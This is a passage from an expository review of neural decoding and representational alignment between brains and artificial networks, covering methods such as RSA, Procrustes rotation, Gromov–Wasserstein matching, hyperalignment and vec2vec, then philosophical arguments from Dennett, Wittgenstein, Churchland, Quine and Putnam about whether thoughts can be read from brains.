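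| Marquardt and colleagues: silent reading | 512 word presentations | New passages, same reader | Low | Medium: uses a language model's word vectors |
| Beliy and colleagues: viewed photographs | Any image in principle | New photographs; new people after one hour | Low | Low: relies on an image generator |

The "low" and "medium" ratings are rough judgments, but no study does well on all four criteria, and improving on one often makes another worse. Rathkopf and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model trained on blind people's brain activity decoded sounds heard by sighted people. This is an unusually hard test of generality, but it involved only four categories. The large vocabularies in the table depend on language models, which add background knowledge.

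Some thoughts will always be more specific than the answers a decoder can choose from. Someone who sees a chair may think "that's a chair" or "that's a Barcelona chair, designed by Mies van der Rohe in 1929". A decoder that can only tell chairs from tables will answer "chair" in both cases and be marked correct.

### Thoughts that nobody prompted

More data may not be enough to decode free thought, because nobody knows how to label the data. Marquardt and colleagues describe the problem as circular. To train a decoder for someone's inner monologue, researchers would need brain recordings matched to a transcript of what the person was thinking at each moment, but they would already need a mind-reading device to get that transcript.

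Researchers can partly get around this in two ways. They can ask people to report a thought afterwards, but the report won't show exactly when the thought occurred, which matters because EEG and MEG patterns change within tens of milliseconds. Or they can tell people what to think and when, but the recording also contains the brain's response to the instruction. Neither method has worked well without surgery. In a 2025 experiment that Marquardt and colleagues describe, Csaky and colleagues recorded one person silently reading or imagining five words. They decoded the silently read words with 30 to 40 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent by chance, but did little better than chance on the imagined words.

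A more promising approach uses an independent record of what the person has in mind. Rathkopf and colleagues describe an experiment by Rissman and colleagues in which people wore cameras around their necks for three weeks. Weeks later, the researchers scanned them while they looked at photographs from their own cameras and from other people's. A decoder could tell with nearly perfect accuracy which photographs came from the person's own life. The correct answer depended on whose memory a photograph matched, so the picture alone did not reveal it, and the researchers could check it without asking the person. But the decoder chose between only two answers and recovered nothing about what each person remembered.

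## Matching the representations of one mind or network with another's

Researchers usually train a separate decoder for each person because no two human brains have neurons that match one to one. Units in artificial networks also don't match. If a programmer trains the same design twice from different random starting weights, unit 12 in the first network will usually be unrelated to unit 12 in the second.

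Two systems that use different cells could still share a pattern of relations between concepts. In both Alice and Bob, the activity for "dog" may be close to the activity for "wolf" and far from the activity for "canoe". If so, there may be an alignment map, a function that turns one system's activity vectors into the other's so that the vectors for the same concept match. A researcher who could already read Alice's concepts could then read Bob's by translating his activity into hers.

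### Comparing distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how two systems relate the same items, without building a map from one system to the other. A researcher presents the items to both systems, measures the distance between the activity vectors for every pair of items within each system (45 distances for ten items), and correlates the two lists of distances. RSA doesn't require matching individual cells across systems, so it can compare a brain with a computer model, a person with an animal, or neural activity with behaviour, as Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) note in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. In a well-known example described in *Representational maps in the brain*, Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared functional MRI scans of people with single-cell recordings from monkeys that had seen the same pictures. In both species, the activity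 patterns for animate and inanimate things were separate.

Two sets of distances can correlate highly even when the underlying patterns don't match. Suppose Alice's activity for three things lies along a line, with lemon at 0, lime at 1 and brick at 10. In Bob, lemon and lime are swapped. The distances for lemon–lime, lemon–brick and lime–brick are 1, 10 and 9 in Alice, and 1, 9 and 10 in Bob. Their correlation is 0.98, although Bob's pattern for "lemon" is in the same position as Alice's pattern for "lime". RSA doesn't detect the swap because the researcher has already assumed that Alice's lemon corresponds to Bob's lemon.

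The neuroscientist Alex Williams, in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, cites a review that found well over 30 measures in use, some nearly identical. One popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is equivalent to RSA with an extra step that subtracts averages. Others measure how well one system's activity predicts the other's. Prediction can work in only one direction, since a large network may contain everything needed to predict a small brain region's activity, along with much that the region lacks. Williams recommends reporting several measures because no single number can establish that two systems are alike.

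### Finding the best rotation

A researcher needs a map to translate activity from one brain to another, and the simplest useful map is a rotation. Suppose we record two cells in each brain and write each cell's activity as the difference from its average, so that negative numbers mean "below average".

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| wolf | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| canoe | (0, 3) | (−3, 0) |

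Individual cells respond quite differently in the two brains, but the distances between the concepts are the same: 1 between dog and wolf, 2.8 between wolf and canoe, and 3.6 between dog and canoe. Turning Alice's points by 90 degrees anticlockwise, which changes (x, y) into (−y, x), puts all three on top of Bob's. The same rotation can be used to predict Bob's activity for other concepts. If Alice's activity for "bone" is (1, 1), Bob's should be (−1, 1).

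Real data never fit perfectly, so researchers look for the rotation R that makes the total squared error as small as possible:

minimise Σ_i |R a_i − b_i|²,

where a_i and b_i are the two systems' vectors for item i. This is called the Procrustes problem, and the standard solution also allows mirror images. With only two cells and no mirror images, we can find the best angle by hand. Add up a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ over the items to get C, and a₁b₂ − a₂b₁ to get S. The best angle is the direction of the point (C, S). Here C is 0 and S is 4 + 5 + 9 = 18, which points straight up, at 90 degrees.

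A rotation preserves the distances between patterns, so it cannot make two brains match if those distances differ. Many researchers use more flexible maps that can also stretch and skew the space, and these can fit even when the brains have nothing in common. With three cells per brain, for example, such a map can send almost any three patterns exactly onto any other three. Researchers therefore have to test the map on items they did not use to fit it.

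### Matching without labels

Both methods need to know which items correspond. Gromov–Wasserstein matching does without this information and uses only the distances within each system. If D_ij is the distance between items i and j in Alice, and D′_kl is the distance between items k and l in Bob, the method looks for the assignment Γ that minimises

Σ_{i,j,k,l} (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl,

where Γ_ik is the share of Alice's item i that the method assigns to Bob's item k. In other words, if two items are close together in Alice, their partners should be close together in Bob. For the lemon example, matching the items by name leaves squared errors of 0, 1 and 1. Matching Alice's lemon with Bob's lime, and her lime with his lemon, leaves no error at all, so this method finds the swap that RSA missed.

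Sometimes several assignments fit equally well. Suppose the four seasons lie at the corners of a square in both brains, in the order spring, summer, autumn, winter. Each season is one unit from its two neighbours and 1.41 units from the opposite season. Alice's spring can go to any of Bob's four corners. Her autumn must then go to the opposite corner, and her summer and winter can fill the other two corners in either order. That makes 4 × 2 = 8 perfect matches out of 24 possible assignments. Only one of the eight is right, and we cannot identify it from the distances alone.

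Adding more concepts can break the tie. If "snow" lies just outside the winter corner, on the line that runs through summer and winter, only two matches remain, which differ in whether spring and autumn are swapped. Adding "blossom" near spring leaves only one, unless blossom is exactly as far from spring as snow is from winter. Matching without labels therefore works only if the real arrangement of concepts is lopsided enough. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that Goldstone and Rogosky showed in 2002 that a program could match two systems of concepts without being told which ones corresponded, and that later work found everyday concepts have enough structure for this. Mathematicians have also proved results about when two systems' representations must agree.

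### Aligning brains with a film

In *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space*, Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011) used rotations to align the brain activity of 21 people who had watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in a scanner, a method they called hyperalignment. They took 1,000 voxels from each person's ventral temporal cortex, a region that helps people recognise objects and faces. Because everyone saw the same film, the researchers could match activity across people moment by moment. They rotated the second person's activity to match the first person's, then the third person's to match the average of those two, and so on through the group. They then repeated the process with the group average as the target.

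To test it, they fitted the rotations on one half of the film, then tried to identify 18-second segments of the other half by comparing one person's activity with only the average activity of everyone else. They picked the right segment from among more than 1,000 others 71 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when they lined up the brains by anatomy alone. The same rotations also worked for still pictures that some of the participants had seen in a separate experiment.

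| Test (chance) | Other people's data, aligned by anatomy | Other people's data, hyperaligned | Person's own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven kinds of face and object (14%) | 45% | 64% | 63% |
| Six animal species (17%) | 37% | 68% | 69% |

The match between the last two columns is impressive, but some information may still have been lost in aligning different people's brain activity. The decoders in the middle column learned from nine or ten other people, so they had far more data than those that learned from one person. The test was also fairly coarse. The decoder could distinguish human faces from dog faces but not men's from women's.

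When the researchers fitted the rotations to responses to the still pictures instead of the film, the alignment worked for those pictures but not for the film. Aligning two brains on a few categories seems to match only the part of the space those categories occupy, so a map fitted to animals may not work for an abstract concept such as justice.

In a later review, *Hyperalignment*, Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020) concluded that brains share the relations among patterns, while the response of any particular spot in the cortex varies from person to person. This fits theories in which concepts are directions or regions in a space better than theories in which each concept has a fixed cell. But each voxel averages over many neurons, so people could still have dedicated cells in different places.

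### Moving a language decoder to another person

The decoder that Huth's team built in 2023 failed when they applied it directly to another person. In *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2024) first mapped the new person's brain activity onto a reference person's. They scanned three people and treated each in turn as the new person, with the other two as references. All three heard the same stories or watched the same silent films, and the researchers trained linear models to predict the activity of each reference voxel from the new person's voxels. When the new person heard a different story, the models converted their brain activity into the activity expected in a reference person's brain. A decoder trained on ten hours of that reference person's data then turned the converted activity into words.

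The transferred decoders recovered the rough meaning of the story. On a measure of similarity in meaning, their output scored 9.2 standard deviations above chance with 70 minutes of shared stories and 8.3 with 70 minutes of silent films. Both scores were a little over half the 15.3 reached by a decoder trained on ten hours of the new person's own data. When data from the new person were limited, the transferred decoder did better than one trained from scratch on the same amount.

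The result with silent films is more surprising because the alignment involved no language. In Airhart (2025), *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia*, a university report on the later journal version, Huth says that the decoder picks up something "above the level of language" that does not depend on whether a story is seen or heard. That may be right, but people who watch a silent film may also describe it to themselves, and people who listen to a story may picture it. Either habit would produce overlapping activity without any shared abstract code. Reviewers of *Modality-Agnostic Decoding of Vision and Language from fMRI*, a similar study, raised this objection.

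Using data from other people also has limits. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found that recording more from each person improved speech decoding more than adding people did, though it tested only eight participants, with 13.5 hours of data each. The new person still has to cooperate, which gives them some privacy protection. But Tang and Huth point out that someone who agrees to be scanned while watching films may not realise that the scans could help decode language from their brain.

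### Colour similarity across people

In the film studies, the researchers knew which moments corresponded. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) matched colours without assuming which ones corresponded, using people's judgments instead of brain recordings. Online volunteers rated how different two colours looked, for pairs drawn from a set of 93 colours. There are 4,371 possible pairs, counting each colour with itself, and no one rated more than 162, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time to estimate the distances between colours for each group. They then used Gromov–Wasserstein matching to pair up the colours of two groups.

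There are about 10¹⁴⁴ ways to match 93 colours one to one, so the program could not try them all. It searched from 200 starting points and kept the best solution. The researchers repeated the whole procedure with 20 random pairs of groups.

| Groups matched | Right colour ranked first | Right colour in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Typical colour vision with typical | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
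| Typical with colour-blind | 4% | 12% |
| Chance | 1% | 5% |

The last comparison shows why matching without labels is a harder test than RSA. In one pair of groups with different colour vision, the distances correlated at 0.66, which many researchers would report as substantial agreement. But the matching failed, apparently because colour-blind people placed reds and greens close together. In simulations with correlations held at about 0.7, label-free matching ranged from almost perfect to no better than chance.

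These are matches between groups, so they don't show that any two individuals see colours alike. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that testing this would take more than 4,000 judgments from each person. They also regard matching structure as necessary, but not sufficient, for two people to have the same experience. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models' colour judgments also line up with those of people with typical vision, but does not conclude that the models see red. Whether matching structure amounts to shared content is a philosophical question.

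Other kinds of concept may match less precisely. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* applied the same method to materials, comparing how people judged them by sight with how they described them in words. The two sets of distances matched for broad categories, but the method could not reliably pair individual items.

### Speakers and listeners

Conversation seems a natural place to look for one person's thought reappearing in another. *Interpersonal Agreement and Disagreement During Face-to-Face Dialogue* describes an early experiment by Stephens and colleagues in which a speaker in a brain scanner told an unrehearsed story from her life, and listeners later heard the recording in the same scanner. The listeners' brain activity rose and fell with the speaker's, more closely in those who understood the story better. The link largely disappeared when the story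 was in a language the listeners didn't know. *Measuring speaker–listener neural coupling with functional near infrared spectroscopy* found the same with another way of measuring blood flow in the brain.

Correlated activity doesn't show what the two brains share. In *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain*, Zada, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) tried to identify it more precisely. They used electrodes on the brain's surface to record five pairs of epilepsy patients as they talked freely face to face. They trained a model to predict the speaker's brain activity from the language model GPT-2's vector for each spoken word, then tested the same model on the listener's activity.

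The speaker's activity about 425 milliseconds before a word began best matched the listener's activity about 125 milliseconds after it began. Vectors that reflected context worked better than fixed ones, which represent "cold" the same way in "cold weather" and "a cold person". Vectors from an untrained GPT-2 did much worse, and random vectors hardly worked.

The speaker's and listener's brains both carry information about words in context, in a form similar enough for one model to predict some of the activity in both. This falls well short of showing that a thought passed directly from one brain to the other. The main analysis averaged activity over many electrodes, which would blur most differences between individual concepts. The fitted weights also did not carry over from one conversation to another, so the researchers had no general map between two people. And the listener heard every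 word, so the thought travelled by sound.

### Whether artificial networks converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as artificial networks get larger and more capable, their representations become more alike, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. They reasoned that pictures and text are both products of the same world, so networks that model either of them well enough should arrive at the same statistical model of that world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to brains. If the idea is right, larger models and models trained on both pictures and text should match brain activity better.

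Huh and colleagues relied mainly on a measure that compares neighbours. Given 1,000 captioned pictures, it identifies, for each picture, the ten pictures closest to it in a vision network and the ten captions closest to its caption in a language network. The score is the average proportion of neighbours the two lists share. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01, and identical neighbours would score 1. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16.

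*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that size alone can make networks look more alike. The CKA score that two unrelated networks get by chance grows roughly in proportion to the number of units per layer divided by the number of items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. This gives 144 chances of a lucky match between two 12-layer networks and 2,304 between two 48-layer networks.

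To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and recalculated the score each time, including the search for the best layers. They counted a match as real only if its score was higher than almost all the shuffled ones. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures that use all the distances. It remained for shared neighbours, though the distances to those neighbours did not agree. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on which things are near each other. This would make translation between networks harder, because knowing that a pattern lies near "dog" and "wolf" does not determine the rotation needed to map one network's patterns onto another's.

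That conclusion is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the trend may have vanished because of how the correction treats the best match over all layers, so overall convergence is still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in more than scale, because one compares which items are neighbours and the other compares the distances between items.

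Another objection concerns the cause of the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.61 for trained models but 0.86 for untrained ones. Untrained models can score high because even an untrained network gives similar vectors to two sentences that share most of their words, and networks with similar designs do so in similar ways. The trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems that they failed to solve. At least some of the similarity therefore comes from shared design and shared text.

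*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers disagree about what the networks converge to. The evidence is strong that separately trained networks group things in similar ways, but much weaker that they share a single model of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the convergence hypothesis also needs to explain what determines a representation's content.

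### Translating between networks

If networks share enough structure, a program should be able to translate between their representations without matched examples. Rishi Jha and colleagues tested this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) with a method called vec2vec. It translates between embedding models, which turn each passage of text into a single vector so that passages with similar meanings have vectors close together. They trained the translator on vectors from two models, but never gave it vectors for the same passage from both.

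The translator is trained to meet several requirements at once. Its translations must resemble real vectors from the second model closely enough that another network, trained to tell the two apart, cannot do so. Translating a vector into the second space and back must return roughly the original, and passages whose vectors were close together must stay close together. For some pairs of models, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, and the method could match more than 8,000 shuffled vectors to their partners without a mistake. The translated vectors alone were also enough to extract information about private emails.

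Vec2vec is better evidence of shared structure than a similarity score, because its translations can be checked passage by passage. Translation would fail if the passages were arranged as evenly as the four seasons, since several matchings would fit equally well. But embedding models are a favourable case, because they all learn to place similar texts together and are trained on much the same sort of writing. Nothing comparable has been done between a brain and a network.

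A good translation doesn't show that two networks use the information in the same way. Model stitching is one way to check. It feeds the translated activity of one network into the later layers of another and tests whether the second can complete the task. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) describes several problems with this test. It works in only one direction, the translation may draw on information the first network ignores, and researchers have successfully stitched together networks trained on quite different tasks.

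Grant's alternative learns a rotation for each network that separates the activity that affects behaviour from the rest. It then swaps only the part that matters:

h_new = Q_B⁻¹[(1 − D) Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A].

Here h_A and h_B are the two networks' activity vectors, Q_A and Q_B are the rotations, and D selects the entries to swap. Suppose both networks count symbols and must then produce one response per symbol. Network A has counted five symbols and B three. After rotation, A's vector is (5, 0.3) and B's is (3, 0.8), where the first entry carries the count. The swap gives (5, 0.8), which the program rotates back and puts into B. If B then produces five responses, the first entries of the two vectors have the same function. The test must also work from B to A.

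Grant used this method on small networks and found that they can represent numbers differently depending on the task they were trained on. The method also revealed differences between versions of a DeepSeek model trained to be toxic and non-toxic. The method normally requires changing the activity of both systems, but Grant proposes a variant for cases where one of them can only be recorded, as is usually true of a brain.

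### From a chess program to grandmasters

People can sometimes learn a concept from a network without a map between its representations and their own. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. They searched for directions in its activity that distinguished the line of play it chose from a worse one. They kept a direction only if positions that exemplified it helped a weaker version of the network find AlphaZero's moves, and if it seemed to go beyond what was already in human games.

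Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions chosen to illustrate these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying. The study had few players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. No one recorded the players' brains, so they may have picked up a different concept that leads to the same moves. Whatever they learned came from examples, as when a student learns from a teacher whose brain isn't a copy of their own.

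### A proposal for telepathy

Under a speculative proposal from 2026, software could carry thoughts directly from one person to another if the hardware were good enough. The proposal assumes implants with about a million times as many channels as the 256 electrodes in a leading speech study, and proceeds as follows.

1. Each person wears a virtual-reality headset and a suit that produces sensations of touch. A model learns to predict their brain activity from what they see and feel, and to do the reverse.
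2. The model learns to predict what the person will say or write, first one second ahead and eventually ten or more. This takes perhaps a few months.
3. A shared translator connects two people. Each can choose when to send and receive, and the signal starts out weak to reduce the risk of psychosis.
4. The two talk while they exchange signals, and correct misunderstandings aloud. If one sends the structure of paraxanthine and the other takes it for caffeine, they can say so, and both the translator and the people adjust.
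5. After about four months, they communicate faster this way than by speech. More people can then join.

The author gives telepathy about a 45 percent chance of failing altogether, and thinks the second step is the most likely to fail. The evidence for that step is thin. The author cited a study in which a decoder was 68 percent accurate, or 45 percent when it had to anticipate speech. A commenter pointed out that the 68 percent came from choosing which of ten phrases, each about four words long, the person had been cued to say. Guessing would have scored 10 percent. The author accepted the correction. Predicting a phrase early is also much easier when the person already knows what to say than when they have yet to compose the sentence.

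The author still expects accuracy to scale well, because the word error rate in the 256-electrode study rose only from 9.1 to 23.8 percent when the vocabulary grew from 50 words to 125,000. But that decoder worked on attempted speech. Every English word is made from the same few dozen sounds, so a decoder that can recognise them can handle a huge vocabulary. Nobody has found a similarly short list of parts for thoughts that a person has not yet put into words.

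In *Super-cooperators*, an essay in Aeon, Lupyan and Clark doubt that this kind of telepathy could work even in principle. Two computers can exchange an email only because engineers agreed on how to encode letters and pictures. Brains share no such code, and Lupyan and Clark see no reason to think that the activity behind Bob's craving for truffle risotto would mean anything to anyone else. In their view, language helps to make people's thoughts match rather than depending on thoughts that already do, and even then people have to work at it. Sending words from brain to brain, they say, would just be "a fancy form of texting".

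The alignment studies count against the strongest version of this view. Using about an hour of films that both people had watched, Tang and Huth converted one person's brain activity into a form that a decoder trained on the other person could partly decode, without a format agreed in advance. But what was decoded was the gist of a story the person was hearing at the time. Lupyan and Clark allow that general states, such as "yes" or "meh", and perhaps mental images might be sent through a common format, but they doubt that arbitrary thoughts could be.

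Lupyan and Clark suggest opening a channel between two people at a young age and letting their brains learn to use it while they do schoolwork or move furniture together. The fourth step of the telepathy proposal is similar, because the pair learn what the signals mean by talking and correcting each other. Neither plan requires the two people's thoughts to share a format at the start. The two sides differ over the result. Lupyan and Clark expect the pair to coordinate better while each person's thoughts stay in their own format.

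Sending a thought to another brain is also harder than reading one. In two experiments from 2014 that Lupyan and Clark describe, researchers recorded one person's brain activity through the scalp and used it to trigger magnetic pulses to another person's brain. In one, the pulse made the receiver's hand press a button in a video game. In the other, the receiver either saw a flash of light or didn't, and a series of these signals could spell out words in a code agreed beforehand. Hyperalignment and the language converters predict a second brain's activity, but no one has yet produced a predicted pattern in a living brain to see whether the person thinks of the same thing.

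## Philosophical arguments about shared concepts and reading thoughts from brains

Better recordings and more data will improve decoders, but some philosophers have argued that even a complete record of a brain's activity might not reveal what the person believes. Some doubt that brains store beliefs in a form that anyone could look up. Others think what a thought is about depends partly on things outside the head.

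### Dennett on brain writing

In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1975) asked whether a brain scientist could find out what a person really believes. In his example, Sam, a respected art critic, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know they are poor and be helping out of loyalty, or love may keep him from seeing their faults. If he would always deny the first explanation, nothing he says or does will settle which is true. The scientist would match Sam's brain states with the beliefs he openly holds, work out the code, and then use it to read any beliefs he hides.

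This plan assumes that the brain stores beliefs as something like sentences, an idea Dennett called "brain writing". Stephen Stich explains in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences* that its supporters offer it as the best hypothesis about what beliefs are, not as part of what people ordinarily mean by "belief". Dennett found the idea tempting and admitted he could not prove it incoherent, so he looked at what it would require.

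The code would need a grammar, so that someone who had learned part of it could read sentences they had never seen. Different sentences would have to differ physically in ways an instrument could detect. The sentences would have to be consistent with each other and with what the person obviously believes. Something in the brain would also have to read them and use them to control behaviour. Dennett uses the locust as an example of a code that fails this last test. Its nervous system carries accurate signals about the position of its wings, but when researchers replaced those signals with random ones, the locust flew just as well.

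A scientist who could read brain writing should also be able to write it. Suppose the scientist inserts the sentence "I have an older brother living in Cleveland" into the brain of Tom, an only child. When a friend asks Tom if he has any siblings, he mentions the brother in Cleveland. The friend then asks for the brother's name. Tom may realise that he has no brother, or he may insist that he is an only child with an older brother. Either way, he has not acquired a normal belief. To give him one, the scientist would have to insert many other beliefs that fit with it, perhaps indefinitely many.

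Dennett's main argument concerns storage.

1. People believe indefinitely many things, such as that New York is not on the moon and that a grain of salt is smaller than an elephant.
2. A brain has no room for a separate sentence for each of them.
3. It must therefore store a core of beliefs and work out the rest when needed.
4. Whatever works out the rest needs information about which sentences to retrieve and what follows from them. If it stores that information as sentences too, it needs another mechanism to use those, and so on without end.
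5. The brain must therefore store some of its information in another form.

A supporter of brain writing can accept all this, because it leaves room for a core of stored sentences. Dennett himself thought the idea fairly plausible for facts people learn in words, such as that Thanksgiving is always on a Thursday. But he pointed out that a stored sentence need not be a belief. He remembered a line from Chekhov, "Balzac was married in Berditchev", and would have answered "Berditchev" for a thousand dollars if asked where Balzac was married, but he did not count the sentence among his beliefs.

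Dennett was more optimistic about reading judgments, by which he meant thoughts that occur to someone at a particular moment. People have them one at a time and in definite words, so a brain could write each one down as it occurred. Reading Sam's judgments would still not settle the question about him, because even if his last thought was that he had fathered a great artist, he might have been deceiving himself.

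Dennett then questioned whether Sam must have one belief or the other if both explain his behaviour equally well. This is the most doubtful step in his argument. Sam's brain might respond to his son's paintings much as it responds to work he openly despises, which would be some evidence that he knows they are bad. That evidence would not be conclusive, since a person can dislike a painting and still believe it is good.

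Brains might also use a code that has no system to learn. A row of nine light bulbs has 512 patterns of on and off, enough for the numbers from 0 to 511. If the patterns follow binary notation, anyone who knows the rule can read a new one. If someone assigned the numbers at random, the bulbs carry just as much information, but learning 100 patterns will not help much with the other 412. Dennett did not have the evidence from decoding experiments. Mitchell and colleagues' models did better than chance on nouns absent from their training, so the brain's code for word meanings must be at least partly systematic, though nobody has shown the same for beliefs.

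### Wittgenstein's seeds

Ludwig Wittgenstein went further in remarks from the late 1940s. He found it natural to suppose that no process in the brain corresponds to thinking, which would make it impossible to read thoughts from brains. He accepted that impulses leave the brain when a person speaks or writes, but he saw no need to trace their order further back, and asked, "Why should this order not proceed, so to speak, out of chaos?" He imagined plants whose seeds always grow into the same kind of plant as their parent, although nothing in the seed corresponds to the plant. You could tell what would grow only by knowing which kind of plant the seed came from.

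Wittgenstein described only a possibility and gave no evidence that brains or seeds are really like this. Seeds are not, since a biologist can identify a species from a seed's DNA. The decoders are evidence that brains are not either, because Kunz and colleagues could not have recovered sentences that people only imagined saying if nothing in the brain corresponded to silent speech.

Wittgenstein's defenders can reply that imagined words are not the same as thoughts. The philosopher Peter Hacker argues that a person can be thinking about a problem even at a moment when nothing is going through their mind. They count as thinking because of what came before and what they can do next. Roger Teichmann compares this to inheriting a house, which doesn't require any particular event inside the heir. The comparison is weak. Someone can inherit a house while asleep and wake up with no new abilities,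 but thinking about a problem usually changes what a person can say and do, and something in the brain must explain that change.

The decoding experiments are less of a challenge to another of Wittgenstein's remarks, that if God had looked into our minds, he could not have seen there whom we were speaking of. Suppose a woman meets one of two identical twins at a party and later thinks, "He was funny." If she had met the other twin and had the same conversation, her brain might be in exactly the same state. Her thought is about one twin and not the other because of whom she met.

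### Churchland, Fodor and Lepore on neural state spaces

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that the content of a brain state is its position in a space of neural activity. On this view, the state for "dog" has its meaning because it lies near "wolf" and far from "canoe". This proposal, called state-space semantics, would explain how a brain could have content without any sentences.

In *Holism* (1992), Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked how two people could occupy the same position in a state space. If each axis is the activity of one neuron, people with different numbers of neurons have different spaces and so cannot share a position. If each axis instead stands for a property, such as brightness or size, two people share a space only if their axes stand for the same properties, which presupposes the sameness of content that the theory was supposed to explain.

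Laakso and Cottrell answered in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), and in a longer article in 2000, by comparing the distances between activity patterns within each network instead of matching the networks' axes. This makes it possible to compare a network that has two units with one that has three.

| | Two-unit network | Three-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| wolf | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
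| canoe | (0, 5) | (0, 3, 4) |

In both networks, the distance from dog to wolf is 1, from dog to canoe is 5, and from wolf to canoe is 5.1. The arrangement is the same although the spaces have different numbers of dimensions. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort colours, varying the format of the input and the number of units in the middle layer. The networks developed similar arrangements of the colours, and Churchland welcomed the result as an answer to Fodor and Lepore.

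Comparing distances does answer the objection about dimensions, but it can only show that two people's concepts are similar, not that they are the same. Suppose we decide that two people share a concept if their distances correlate at 0.9 or more. Alice and Bob might score 0.95, and so might Bob and Carol, while Alice and Carol score as little as 0.81. Alice would then share the concept with Bob, and Bob with Carol, but Alice would not share it with Carol, which is impossible if sharing a concept means having the same one.

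Fodor and Lepore also worried about how to separate what people mean by a word from what else they believe. Someone who has been bitten may place "dog" closer to "danger" than a dog breeder does. If these distances determine content, the two people have slightly different concepts, and when one says that dogs are dangerous and the other denies it, they are partly talking about different things. It seems more natural to say that they disagree about the same animals. Churchland can reply that similar concepts are enough for communication and for predicting what people will do. That is a good reply for someone building a decoder, but accepting it means giving up the claim that two people can think exactly the same thing.

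As with RSA, the experimenter has to specify which states correspond, and the distances alone don't determine what the states are about. Three musical notes could have the same pattern of distances as three colours. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues also warn that comparing geometries can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about the mechanisms behind them.

### Quine and rival translations

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached parts of one. To decide between them, the linguist could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot and ask whether they are the same gavagai. But the linguist has also had to translate the word for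 "same", and translating that word differently can make the answer fit either translation of "gavagai". The same problem could arise with two patterns of neural activity.

| | First scheme | Second scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern P | rabbit | undetached rabbit part |
| Pattern Q | is the same as | belongs to the same animal as |
| Correct answer for the ear and the foot | yes | yes |

Quine later gave a general method for making rival schemes. Every pattern that stood for a thing now stands for the region of space the thing occupies, and "is a dog" becomes "is a region occupied by a dog". Every complete thought is still true or false in the same circumstances, although each of its parts stands for something else. Quine concluded that no fact makes one scheme right and the other wrong, which is a stronger claim than that we cannot find out which is right. Adding "snow" and "blossom" settled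 which scheme was right for the four seasons, but Quine thought that no amount of data would settle some cases.

Recording neurons provides more evidence than listening to speech. If pattern P resembled the patterns for "handle" and "wheel", we would have some reason to think it stands for a part. Quine could answer that we chose the labels "handle" and "wheel" under the first scheme and could change those too. The choice between schemes then depends on whether simplicity is evidence of truth or merely convenient. David Lewis thought that a correct interpretation should, other things being equal, assign natural kinds, such as rabbits, rather than contrived ones. Most scientists would probably agree, but recordings alone cannot show that Lewis was right.

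For most purposes, the choice between the two schemes makes no difference, because both predict the same behaviour. Someone who wants to know whether a person expects to see a rabbit, for example, can use either.

### Twin Earth

In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. But human brains contain a lot of water, so a person on Twin Earth could not have quite the same brain as a person here. Rainey (2025), in *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content*, avoids this problem by retelling the story with gold.

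Externalism is the view that neural activity alone does not determine what a thought is about. Suppose Ann on Earth and her double on Twin Earth have identical brains and identical neural activity as each looks at her ring and thinks, "This is gold." According to externalists, Ann's thought is about gold, and her double's is about a metal that looks the same but has a different structure. If someone secretly swapped the rings, both thoughts would be false, though neither woman would notice. If externalism is right, a decoder that outputs "gold" for both women is wrong about one of them.

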